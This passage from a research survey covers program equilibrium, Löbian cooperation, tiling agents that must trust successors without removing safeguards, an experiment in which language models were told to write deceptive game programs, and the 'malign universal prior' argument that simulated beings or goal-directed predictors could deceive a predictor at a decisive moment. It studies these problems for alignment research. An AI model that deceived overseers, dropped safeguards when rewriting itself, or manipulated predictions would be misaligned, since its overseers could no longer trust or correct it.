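One substitute, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than the one it predicts for its opponent. Two NicerBots raise each other's probability of cooperating to 1, but an opponent can exploit the margin. If the margin is 0.1, NicerBot always cooperates with an opponent that cooperates 90 percent of the time. That opponent gets 1 + 3 − 0.9 = 3.1, more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating. Oesterheld's program avoids this because it cooperates less whenever its opponent cooperates less.

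Another approach keeps the proofs but replaces Löb's theorem with a simpler lemma by James Payor. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) explains the lemma with a group of people. Let x mean "everyone in the group cooperates". The sentence □x → x means that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it does cooperate, which Critch calls trustworthiness. Suppose every member cooperates if they find a proof that the group is trustworthy. PA can then prove □(□x → x) → x, so by Payor's lemma, PA proves x.

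1. If x is true, then □x → x is true as well. PA can prove this, so it also proves □x → □(□x → x).
2. Combining this with the members' rule, PA proves □x → x.
3. PA has now proved that the group is trustworthy, so it also proves □(□x → x). By the members' rule, it proves x.

The proof uses neither a self-referring sentence nor the fact that whatever is provable is provably provable. Each member looks for a proof that the group is trustworthy, whereas FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates, so this isn't simply a shorter proof about FairBot.

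Demski (2026), in *Comparing Payor & Löb*, thinks Payor's lemma will be easier to adapt to probabilities than Löb's theorem. Someone can be confident that their beliefs are accurate without believing any particular claim, so a version of Löb's theorem for uncertain beliefs would prove too much. Demski also finds that cooperation based on Löb's theorem can depend on exactly how strong each agent's axioms are, especially for decision procedures more general than FairBot's. If an agent is confident that two axiom systems are sound, it seems wrong for cooperation to depend on which one it uses.

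### Language models that write the programs

Language models can read and write such programs, so researchers can now run experiments on these games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, began by testing whether models could predict what a program would do. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked models whether each would cooperate in all 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was the most accurate, at 87.6 percent. Its accuracy was still 84.2 percent after the researchers replaced every name in the code with meaningless strings. Models were less accurate on programs that used randomness.

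In a second experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs for both players in two games. One was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other, players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's coins. Each run had 10 stages. Before writing a new program, each player could read the code its opponent had used in the previous stage. The researchers told some players only to maximize their score, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive when it helped. They repeated each pairing 10 times.

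The players instructed to deceive made the most attempts at exploitation, and only they wrote feints into their code, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents in either game. This is limited evidence about how well visible code protects against deception, because one model wrote all the programs. The experiment also didn't test cooperation based on Löb's theorem. The programs analysed their opponent's text and past moves, which is closer to what the early tournament programs did than to a search for proofs.

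### Code that the opponent can read and trust

Every version of the result assumes that each player can read the program that will act for the other. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code one of the most artificial features of their model. Oesterheld suggests that such an exchange could sometimes be realistic, for example if a charity published the code of the AI system that decides how much it donates. But other charities would still need to know that the system was running the published code.

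Duclaux and colleagues prove that cooperation can depend entirely on this premise. If each player can make its program take any action without changing what the other player observes, programs can sustain only outcomes that were already stable in the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. This condition could hold if players only test each other's programs on sample inputs, since a program could cooperate in every test and defect in the real game.

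In other simulations, each of eight programs, including a version of FairBot, received only probabilities for which program it was facing. It cooperated if the total probability of the programs it would have cooperated with under full information was high enough. When the required probability was 80 percent and the information removed 47 percent of the uncertainty about the opponent, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48 percent, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed complete information to cooperate.

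The sharp threshold is less certain than the general trend. The outcomes of some pairings in the simulation depend on the same kind of open question about proof lengths as PrudentBot, and the researchers assumed that programs could not find the relevant proofs. When they assumed that programs could find them, populations with enough information still reached full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

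## Whether an agent can trust its successors

Löb's theorem helps programs that can read each other's code cooperate, but it also makes it hard for an agent that acts on proofs to approve a copy of itself. An advanced AI system might rewrite its own code or build a more capable replacement, and people would want each new version to keep the old one's safeguards. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of MIRI tried to design an agent that makes only changes that preserve those safeguards. They found that an agent with the simplest design can't approve any successor that reasons the way it does, a problem they called the *Löbian obstacle*.

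Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent keeps its goals because it can predict exactly what each modified version of itself would do. The agent in this section also wants to keep its goals, but it can't predict its successor in that much detail.

### Approving only what one can prove

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove in T, a system at least as strong as PA, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to switch on a successor that follows the same rule.

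1. The successor will take an action b only if T proves that b is safe. The agent can establish this by reading the successor's code.
2. To approve the successor, the agent must prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.
3. It therefore has to get from "T proves that b is safe" to "b is safe", for every b the successor might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only if it already proves that b is safe.

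The agent can therefore approve the successor only by checking every action it might take. If the successor will read 20 on–off sensors before acting, that could mean checking more than a million situations, and an agent that could do this would have little need for a successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Vingean Principle*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, requires an account of trust to work even when the agent can't predict what its successor will do.

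The obstacle applies only to proofs the agent hasn't seen. If the successor sends it a finished proof, the agent can check every line and accept the conclusion. But the agent's own later self will also act on proofs that nobody has found yet, so the agent has no proof that it should leave itself running.

One workaround is to give the successor a weaker system. Let T₀ be PA, and let each system Tₙ₊₁ add to Tₙ every statement of the form "if Tₙ proves A, then A". An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃. After five replacements the agent uses plain PA and can't approve another successor in this way. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ allows more replacements, but they still run out. Starting with a system that contains every Tₙ doesn't help either, because the first successor has to use a particular Tₙ, and there are only finitely many systems below it.

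Benja Fallenstein found a method, called *parametric polymorphism*, that avoids this decline. It adds to PA a symbol κ for a whole number that the axioms never specify. New axioms state that if κ is greater than 0 and the system proves something about κ, then the same thing is true of κ − 1. Each agent now acts only if it can prove that no accident will happen for at least κ days.

1. The agent knows that tomorrow's successor will act only if it proves that the following κ days will be free of accidents.
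2. By the new axioms, the agent can conclude that at least κ − 1 days from tomorrow will be free of accidents.
3. If the agent can also prove that today will be safe, it has proved that κ days from today will be, so it approves the successor.

If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The successor uses the same system as the agent, so the line of successors can continue forever. In the discussion of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, someone suggested that the line must still end because a later agent would discover that κ had reached 0. The reply was that these agents never discover anything about κ.

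The method's weakness is that its axioms are true even when κ is 0, so the agent can't prove that κ is at least 1. Someone outside the system can show that the axioms hold for every whole-number value of κ, which means the agents will be safe for any number of days, but the agents can't prove this about themselves.

### Was there ever an obstacle?

Some critics think the problem is unimportant in practice. One points out that people predict their own behaviour well enough without proving that their reasoning is sound. Programmers also routinely prove facts about particular programs, even though no method can do this for all programs.

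A defender of the research answers that an agent might modify itself a great many times. If each of a billion changes has a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the agent's goals, the chance that none of them does is only about 37 percent. The defender doubts that ordinary human reasoning can make anyone confident enough about each change, and knows of no method except formal proof that could.

Another critic argues that the obstacle was never real. An agent that acts on proofs in a system L must already believe that L is sound, or it would have no reason to act on them. This belief isn't one of L's axioms, just as a chess program doesn't contain a statement that it has the right rules of chess. The critic concludes that the agent can trust a successor that uses L, because the agent's belief in L applies to any proof in L, whoever finds it.

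The main objection is that the agent now relies on more than L. Its full set of beliefs, L′, is L plus the belief that L is sound. The agent can trust a successor that relies only on L, but not one that relies on L′, as the agent itself does. Adding the belief that L′ is sound creates a still stronger system with the same problem, and a system that included a belief in its own soundness would be inconsistent. If the belief that L is sound has no effect on what the agent does, the agent is the same as before and still can't approve its successor.

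The critic then proposed that both agents hold the beliefs in L′ but accept only proofs in L. The objector thought this restated the obstacle, because the agent would still be using a stronger system than the one it could endorse.

An agent can safely let another program search for proofs in L if it checks the results, so the critic is right about that kind of delegation. But Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent has to approve its successor's actions in advance, by proof, and Löb's theorem prevents that. As the objector noted, the difficulty comes from combining a proof system with a rule for acting on its proofs, so a designer can avoid it by changing either one.

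### Trust without certainty

Armstrong (2013) pointed out in *Probabilistic Löb theorem* that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic beliefs. Suppose an agent believes A if it gives A a probability of at least 99 percent. In the usual proof of Löb's theorem, the agent believes "if I believe L, then A" and "I believe L", and therefore believes A. If each of the first two beliefs has a probability of 99 percent, A is guaranteed a probability of only 98 percent, which is below the threshold, so the proof can't continue.

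This gap disappears if believing something means being completely certain of it. In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a scheme that also blocks the proof in that case, by making the agent slightly unsure of its own probabilities. An example is the sentence "I give this sentence a probability below 30 percent", which would be false if the agent gave it exactly 30 percent and true if it gave 29. In the scheme, the agent gives the sentence 30 percent but isn't sure of the exact figure. It thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the figure is slightly below 30, and is certain that it lies between 29.99 and 30.01.

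Christiano and colleagues proved that an agent can have consistent beliefs of this kind about every sentence at once, though their proof doesn't provide a way to compute those beliefs. A commenter on Armstrong's post observed that such beliefs violate the probabilistic version of Löb's theorem, so that version can't be proved, even by a cleverer argument.

A related solution changes the logic of belief. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, points out that the proof of Löb's theorem works for belief as well as provability. Besides self-referring sentences, the proof needs only the same three facts about provability, restated for beliefs. One of them becomes *positive introspection*, the principle that if the agent believes something, it believes that it believes it.

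Ahrenbach shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief meet these conditions once they allow self-reference. One of them, KD45, also includes the principle that the agent never believes a contradiction. The agent then believes that its beliefs are consistent, and it follows from Löb's theorem that it believes a contradiction. Philosophers could avoid this by banning self-referring sentences, but Ahrenbach objects that people understand such sentences and that advanced AI systems will too. A logic that keeps the other conditions can avoid Löb's theorem only by giving up positive introspection. Christiano's agent also lacks positive introspection when it is unsure of its exact probabilities.

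Logical inductors provide a form of self-trust that a program can compute. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, in the long run, an inductor's price for a sentence today matches the price it now expects that sentence to have on a later day. For example, if it assigns equal probability to next month's price being 90 or 30 cents, today's price should be about 60 cents. If today's price were 50 cents, a trader could buy now and expect to sell at a profit.

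They also proved a closer counterpart to "if PA proves A, then A". If the inductor supposes that its later probability for a sentence will be above 90 percent, it now gives the sentence a probability of at least about 90 percent. The cutoff has to be slightly blurred because of sentences like "my later probability for this sentence will be below 90 percent". With a sharp cutoff, an inductor that supposed its later probability for that sentence would be above 90 percent would have to conclude that the sentence was false.

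The original obstacle fails the second-setting test because it arises only when the agent requires proof. But a logical inductor's self-trust covers only its later beliefs, and an agent can trust what its later self will believe and still disagree with what it will do.

### A theorem for whole policies

In *counterfactual mugging*, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads. Being willing to pay is worth $45 on average (half of $100 minus half of $10). An agent that decides after seeing heads gains nothing by paying, so it refuses. Before the flip, such an agent would want to change its code so that it would pay, even though it expects its later self to have accurate beliefs.

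Updateless decision theory avoids this conflict by evaluating choices with the agent's original probabilities, even after the coin has landed. It seems to give an agent no reason to modify itself, but Demski wrote in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (August 2024) that he knew of no theorem showing this. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves several such theorems, but describes the proofs as sketches.

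A property *tiles* if an agent that has it does not want to remove it from later versions of itself. Demski and colleagues usually apply the term to a set of properties, because the reasons for keeping one property depend on others that must also last. In their terms, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. This definition also covers people who trust an AI system and an AI system that leaves people free to correct it.

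Their simplest theorem is about UDT 1.1, which chooses a complete policy, with a response to every possible observation, in a single calculation. The theorem assumes *fairness*, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour. Under this assumption, an agent that rewires its circuits does no better or worse than one that only pretends to, as long as both act the same way afterwards.

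1. Take any policy that includes self-modification.
2. Some other policy produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification.
3. By the fairness assumption, the two policies have the same expected utility.
4. The agent therefore never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification.

The theorem allows ties, so the agent might still remove a safeguard if it expected this to make no difference to its utility. Whether it does so depends on how it breaks ties.

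Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because an environment could penalize agents for staying the same. But the assumption is false when others respond to an agent's code as well as its behaviour, as the equality-test program does and as Omega does in Soares's game with two robots.

Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying for another reason. The agent makes every choice in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision. They also consider it unrealistic for a powerful agent to work out all its responses in advance.

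### Choosing one action at a time

An earlier version of the theory, UDT 1.0, chooses an action only for the observation the agent has actually made. The agent may be unsure how it would respond to other observations, so it has to trust itself, but it can fail to coordinate with itself.

Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and forgets the first press before making the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that its other press will be red, pressing red has an expected value of $4.50 and pressing green $1. It may therefore press red both times. But if it could press green the first time and rewire itself to press green again, it would get $10, so it wants to modify itself.

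Demski and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming *policy coordination*, which says that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent must judge each of that policy's actions to be at least as good as its own action in the same situation. Together with fairness, this implies that the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did. By fairness, a policy with the same outward behaviour but no self-modification is equally good overall. By policy coordination, the agent must then judge that policy's action to be at least as good as the self-modifying one, which contradicts the supposed preference.

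The button example violates the assumption, because pressing green twice is the better policy overall even though the agent judges each green press to be worse. Demski and colleagues concede that their agent trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

They therefore prove another theorem in which the agent reasons about how its later self will decide. Imagine that the agent acts in the morning and again in the afternoon, and could use its morning action to fix its afternoon response. The theorem assumes the following:

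- Each self-modification fixes the response to one other observation and doesn't cause further modifications.
- Fixing a response is worth exactly as much as if the agent would have given that response anyway.
- The agent is certain that it chooses by the rule of UDT 1.0, though it may not know what it will choose.
- Looking for the best afternoon action by itself gives the same answer as looking for the best pair of morning and afternoon actions.
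- Relying on the afternoon self to find its part of the best pair is worth at least as much as specifying that action now. Demski and colleagues call this *faith in joint argmax*.

Fixing the afternoon response then means choosing a particular pair of actions, which can't be worth more than the best pair. By the last assumption, the agent expects to do at least as well if it leaves the afternoon choice to its later self, so it has no reason to fix that choice in advance.

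This theorem comes much closer to the Vingean Principle, because the agent doesn't need to know what its later self will do. But faith in joint argmax requires the agent to know how good the later choice will be, or to overestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you know which move it is. If the best pair is worth 10 and the agent thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its later self will blunder and get 0, leaving the choice open is worth only 8, so the agent would rather commit to the afternoon response now.

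Faith in joint argmax plays the same role here as "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe" did for the proof-based agent. Each lets the agent conclude that an action is good from the fact that its later self will approve it. Löb's theorem prevents the proof-based agent from establishing its principle in general. The theorem doesn't prevent an agent that uses probabilities from believing such a principle, but that agent still needs a reason to believe it. Both agents therefore need an unproved assumption about their later selves, although nobody has shown that every possible theory of trust must include one.

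A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, considers an agent that slightly misjudges the value of its later choice. If the agent undervalues that choice by at most 0.1, modifying itself can seem at most 0.1 better than its best ordinary action, because no other step in the proof increases the error. The paper also argues that a learning agent like the one Oesterheld and colleagues designed could reduce this error, on average, by facing the same kind of choice repeatedly. This would not help an agent that can rewrite itself only once.

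### The missing prior

Demski and colleagues hope to replace these assumptions about self-knowledge with a theory of limited reasoners, starting from logical induction. One problem is that an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs are almost arbitrary.

They use another version of counterfactual mugging to describe what they want instead. The coin now has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent watches some practice flips first. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing the flips it actually saw, the agent should use them as evidence. It should pay if it estimates the chance of heads to be below 10/11, so it should refuse after 20 heads in a row, when the estimate is 21/22. But if the predictor considers what the agent would do after every possible series of practice flips, the agent should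 pay no matter which flips it saw.

An updateless agent with a good prior therefore uses new information unless it has a reason not to. Demski and colleagues want a limited reasoner to treat the results of its own calculations the same way, but it isn't clear what should count as an observation when the agent is only thinking. One option is the agent's entire belief state, but a sentence describing that state is too long for the inductor to have priced it. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a way to extend prices to such sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few more conditions would be enough for a tiling theorem, but they haven't proved one.

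Demski continues this work in *Coherent Care*, which builds a kind of fairness into the definition of a decision problem by letting the problem depend on what the agent would choose in various situations, but not on its source code. UDT gives the best possible procedure for any such problem in which the agent's expectations match what actually happens, but only if someone supplies the right prior. Demski counts this as a real drawback of the theory, because the theory doesn't settle which mathematical truths the prior should already include.

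## Whether simulated agents could manipulate the universal prior

An updateless agent depends heavily on its prior, and the best-known candidate is AIXI's universal prior. In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that intelligent beings inside some of the programs this prior considers might manipulate its predictions, which would make the prior "malign". Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

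1. The universal prior weighs programs by length, however long they take to run.
2. Some short programs simulate a whole universe with simple laws, in which intelligent life evolves and spreads.
3. Such a program outputs the state of some part of its universe, such as one location at regular intervals. The inhabitants work out which locations a short program would be likely to use, and take control of them.
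4. They also work out where, in other universes, someone bases important decisions on the universal prior, and what data that person's predictor will have seen.
5. They reproduce those data, so their program predicts well and gains weight.
6. When an important decision comes up, they change their output to influence it.

If they succeed, the prior's predictions are skewed on purpose.

A program that predicts what a camera will record by simulating our universe has to specify that universe and then single out one camera on one planet. The inhabitants' program doesn't need to describe the camera, because they find it by working out who makes important decisions. Xu estimates that a universe with intelligent life takes only 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify.

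Nobody knows the real lengths of the two programs, and the result depends heavily on them. Suppose the honest program needs 1,000 bits. The program with the simulated agents needs 600 for its universe and output rule, 10 more because only one such civilization in 1,000 would try to manipulate the prior, and 30 more because the inhabitants divide their efforts among a billion decisions. At 640 bits, it has 2³⁶⁰ times the weight of the honest program. If the honest program needed only 600 bits, it would instead have about a trillion times the weight of the other.

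One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then deceives must be longer than one that only predicts correctly. Xu replies that the program contains no instructions to deceive, because the simulated inhabitants think of it themselves. Another objection is that civilizations with different goals would cancel out each other's influence. Xu replies that the simplest universe might have most of the influence over a given decision.

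*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a case in which people use a predictor to find out in advance what someone in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. If the simulated agents' program dominates the prediction, the answer could be a message they composed to manipulate the reader. The predictor's past accuracy offers no protection, because their program and the honest one made the same predictions until then. The honest program limits the universal predictor to at most 1,000 mistakes, but one mistake at the right moment may be enough to manipulate the reader.

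### What the inhabitants would have to know

Step 4 requires the inhabitants to work out the universal prior's predictions, but they live inside a program, and no program can compute that prior. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof. For any predictor that a program can compute, a program can also generate a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 50 percent. The predictor never learns this sequence, but a universal predictor would, so no program can compute a universal predictor. A program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right prediction, but it can't compute how close the current guess is.

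*Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (nostalgebraist, 2024) concludes that the inhabitants could influence the real universal prior but can't reason about it well enough to use that influence, because they can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use a computable substitute, but a practical substitute would favour fast programs. It would give little weight to a program that has to simulate a whole universe before producing anything useful, so the inhabitants couldn't influence it.

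Simulation also takes too long. To see how someone will use their output, the inhabitants would have to simulate a universe in which a predictor runs their own universe. This inner copy always runs more slowly than the original, because the simulation has to include irrelevant stars and galaxies. If the copy takes 1,000 years to advance one year, the inhabitants will find out how the predictor used their output long after it was read, when they can no longer change it.

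Defenders of the argument reply that the inhabitants could reason about other universes without simulating them in detail. One compares them to an expert who is competing with nine others to advise a government. The expert can guess which signals the officials will trust without building a copy of the government. Another imagines a universe whose inhabitants live near its centre and leave a plaque there. Anyone who simulates that universe and looks at its centre will read their message, so the inhabitants can send it without computing the prior. But the plaque wouldn't affect a prediction about our camera, because the inhabitants' program would first have to match everything the camera has already recorded.

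The inhabitants also can't observe which part of their universe the program outputs. For every program that outputs 1 when a certain location is in a certain state, there may be an equally short one that outputs 0. The easiest locations to specify may be out of reach, for example if the program starts reading them before life evolves. Christiano answers that the honest program faces a similar difficulty, since a particular camera in a particular year is also hard to specify. The inhabitants' program only has to be simple compared with other programs that predict equally well.

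### Regular and singular idealizations

One could avoid the problem of computing the prior by giving every program an oracle for it. The inhabitants would have only an approximation, but a theorist might hope that a good one leads to nearly the same result. In the discussion of the 2024 essay, nostalgebraist objected that this idealization might remove the mechanism that decides the outcome.

The objection uses the distinction between regular and singular limits. Setting a small quantity ε to 0 is a *regular* idealization if the true solution needs only a small correction, and a *singular* one if the true solution differs in kind however small ε is. The equation εx² + x − 1 = 0 is an example of a singular problem:

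| ε | First root | Second root |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | −100.99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | −10,001.00 |
| 0 | 1 | None |

Setting ε to 0 gives a good estimate of the first root but misses the second. Making ε smaller doesn't bring the second root closer to any solution of the simplified problem. A physical example from nostalgebraist is the thin layer of air next to an aircraft wing. It takes up almost no space, but engineers who leave it out get the forces on the wing badly wrong.

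In Christiano's argument, ε is the error in the inhabitants' approximation of the prior. Inhabitants with an oracle consult the same prior that contains their own program, while those without one consult an approximation, which contains programs whose inhabitants consult a cruder approximation, and so on. The outermost prediction depends on this series, which doesn't exist in the version with an oracle. That is why nostalgebraist thinks the idealization is probably singular, but admits to not knowing what effect the series has on the prediction. The error also may not be small, since the universal prior involves running every program at once.

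The outcome depends on how errors pass from one level to the next. Suppose each level adds 1 percent error. If each level also passes on all the error from the level below, the errors can add up to 100 percent after 100 levels. If each level passes on only half, the total stays below 2 percent (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), and the idealization is regular.

A defender of Christiano's argument thinks the second case is more likely, though not certain. A chess program has to account for an opponent who is anticipating its replies, but it can still play well if it treats the moves deep in this chain as random. A rough model of the deeper levels may therefore be enough. This example is weaker than it looks, because programmers can test the shortcut by watching the program play. The inhabitants never find out whether their influence worked, so they can't learn from experience which approximations are good enough.

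The defender also suggested modelling the situation with reflective oracles. Another participant doubted that anyone could send a useful message this way. If the inhabitants always do the opposite of what the oracle predicts, its only consistent answer is a coin flip. If they do whatever it predicts, many answers are consistent and nothing determines which one it gives. The defender replied that narrowing 2¹⁰⁰ possible actions down to two would still convey 99 bits of information. Both wanted a proper mathematical model, but neither had one. Much of the debate is in informal essays, ten of which appear in LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*.

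### Changing the prior

Christiano's argument relies on the universal prior ignoring how long programs run. A *speed prior* also penalizes running time. In the version Xu describes, a program's weight is

2^(−length) / running time

so each doubling of the running time costs as much as one extra bit of length. A program that runs for 10⁶⁰ steps loses about 199 bits, and one that runs for 10¹⁵ steps loses about 50. This helps a fast honest program by about 150 bits, which is less than the gap of 360 bits in the earlier example. If the honest program also simulates a whole universe, it may lose as much as the other. A penalty of this size makes manipulation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

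*Some problems with making induction benign* gives a reason to doubt that a speed prior would be enough even against slow simulations. A program could avoid simulating a universe by reasoning abstractly about the probability that aliens control what the predictor sees, and this reasoning might be both short and fast. One commenter asked how such a program could predict the aliens' output without simulating them, and why it would get more weight than a program describing an Earth that no aliens control. These are good questions, because the program must produce a particular message, and a general argument that aliens exist doesn't determine which one.

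Xu also reports an argument by Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, that a fast program can contain wasteful parts. Finding the fastest way to do a task takes time, so the program with the shortest total running time may use a slower method that takes less time to find. The time this method wastes could go towards manipulation.

Changing the universal machine can make a much bigger difference. Sterkenburg notes that the probabilities two universal priors assign to the same sequence can differ by any ratio, depending on which machines define them. The universal machine therefore determines which civilization, if any, controls a prediction, so any specific forecast of manipulation fails the encoding test. Every universal prior does give some weight to manipulative inhabitants, but that is trivial because it gives some weight to every program. Xu describes the argument as closer to a claim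 that one suitable civilization exists than to a claim about all of them. It therefore doesn't pass the typicality test unless someone shows that such a civilization would dominate under most reasonable machines.

Xu suggests that designers could use this dependence as a defence by letting precise details of history determine the universal machine. The inhabitants would then need a simulation that takes a great deal of computing power to know which prior to target. This might fail if some universes have plenty of computing power, or if civilizations can coordinate. The prior also doesn't have to favour short programs, because, as Sterkenburg points out, the guarantee of eventual accuracy depends on giving every hypothesis in its class some positive weight. Designers could reduce the weight of suspicious programs without losing this guarantee, but they would need a way to identify them.

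Limiting the predictor's computing power changes the argument again. In a 2025 discussion of the malign prior, one participant proposed considering only programs up to a certain length and stopping each after a fixed time. This predictor is computable, and its errors are bounded in a similar way to those of the universal prior, at least relative to programs within its length and time limits. But its programs still can't compute its exact predictions by running all the other programs. There are about a trillion 40-bit programs, so running them all could take about a trillion times the time allowed for one.

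The time limit would usually exclude any program that simulates a universe like ours, whether or not its predictions are honest. Someone with far more computing power might run such programs long enough for their inhabitants to affect the predictions, but no actual predictor could. The claim that simulated civilizations would control a predictor's output therefore fails the limit test for any realistic amount of computing. A critic of the proposal warned instead that the best remaining program might be an efficient predictor with goals of its own, which could predict accurately until a false prediction served those goals. This worry doesn't depend on a simulated universe, but it does depend on having a reason to expect that the best program has goals.

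*Some problems with making induction benign* extends the argument to neural networks. It suggests that networks that never reuse their parameters would be safe, because each extra step of computation needs its own parameter values, much as if a program had to be longer to run longer. Large image-recognition networks, which apply the same parameters across a whole picture, could in principle simulate a simple universe, though this doesn't show that training would produce such a simulation.

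### The argument without the universal prior

Some defenders of the manipulation argument think it does not need the universal prior. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, applies the same reasoning to an honest superintelligent predictor. If the predictor concludes that it is probably in a simulation, its honest forecasts will depend on what it expects the simulators to do next.

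According to a review of Xu's essay, this version requires an agent that prefers simple explanations, uses hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations, and is intelligent enough to estimate what other civilizations want. The second condition describes a dualistic agent like AIXI. Such an agent has to explain why it sees the world from one particular place, and a short explanation may be that someone is simulating that place because it matters. The reviewer thinks a reliable defence would have to remove this dualism. A reader replied that people rarely become 95 percent certain of such abstract arguments, and that concrete attachments, such as those to their families, usually outweigh them.

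Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, reaches a similar conclusion. He used to think that if the universal prior gave serious weight to the possibility of a simulation, people should too, so there was no attack. He now accepts that the prior has a flaw that simulators might exploit. It doesn't account for being run on a computer inside the world, so it may give more weight to simulation as an explanation than it should.

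Wyeth still lists many obstacles. The other universe must be simple, produce life fairly early and have enormous computing power, and its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing universes they will never see. They must also specify when to interfere. At most 1,023 moments can be specified in fewer than 10 bits, because there are only that many binary strings that short. As moments pass without interference, the predictor should learn that interference is rare, but this could take many years, and important moments might remain a concern. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

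The simpler version only partly passes the second-setting test. It no longer depends on the universal machine, but it still assumes that many civilizations would spend resources on manipulating strangers. In the same 2024 discussion, nostalgebraist argued that if these civilizations also rely on such predictors, each is a possible victim. If they all reason alike, any that manipulates others can expect the same in return, so they all do better by leaving predictors alone. A naive predictor would still be vulnerable to a civilization that has no reason to fear being manipulated itself. The premise test therefore depends on the motives of beings nobody has observed, which neither side can reliably estimate.
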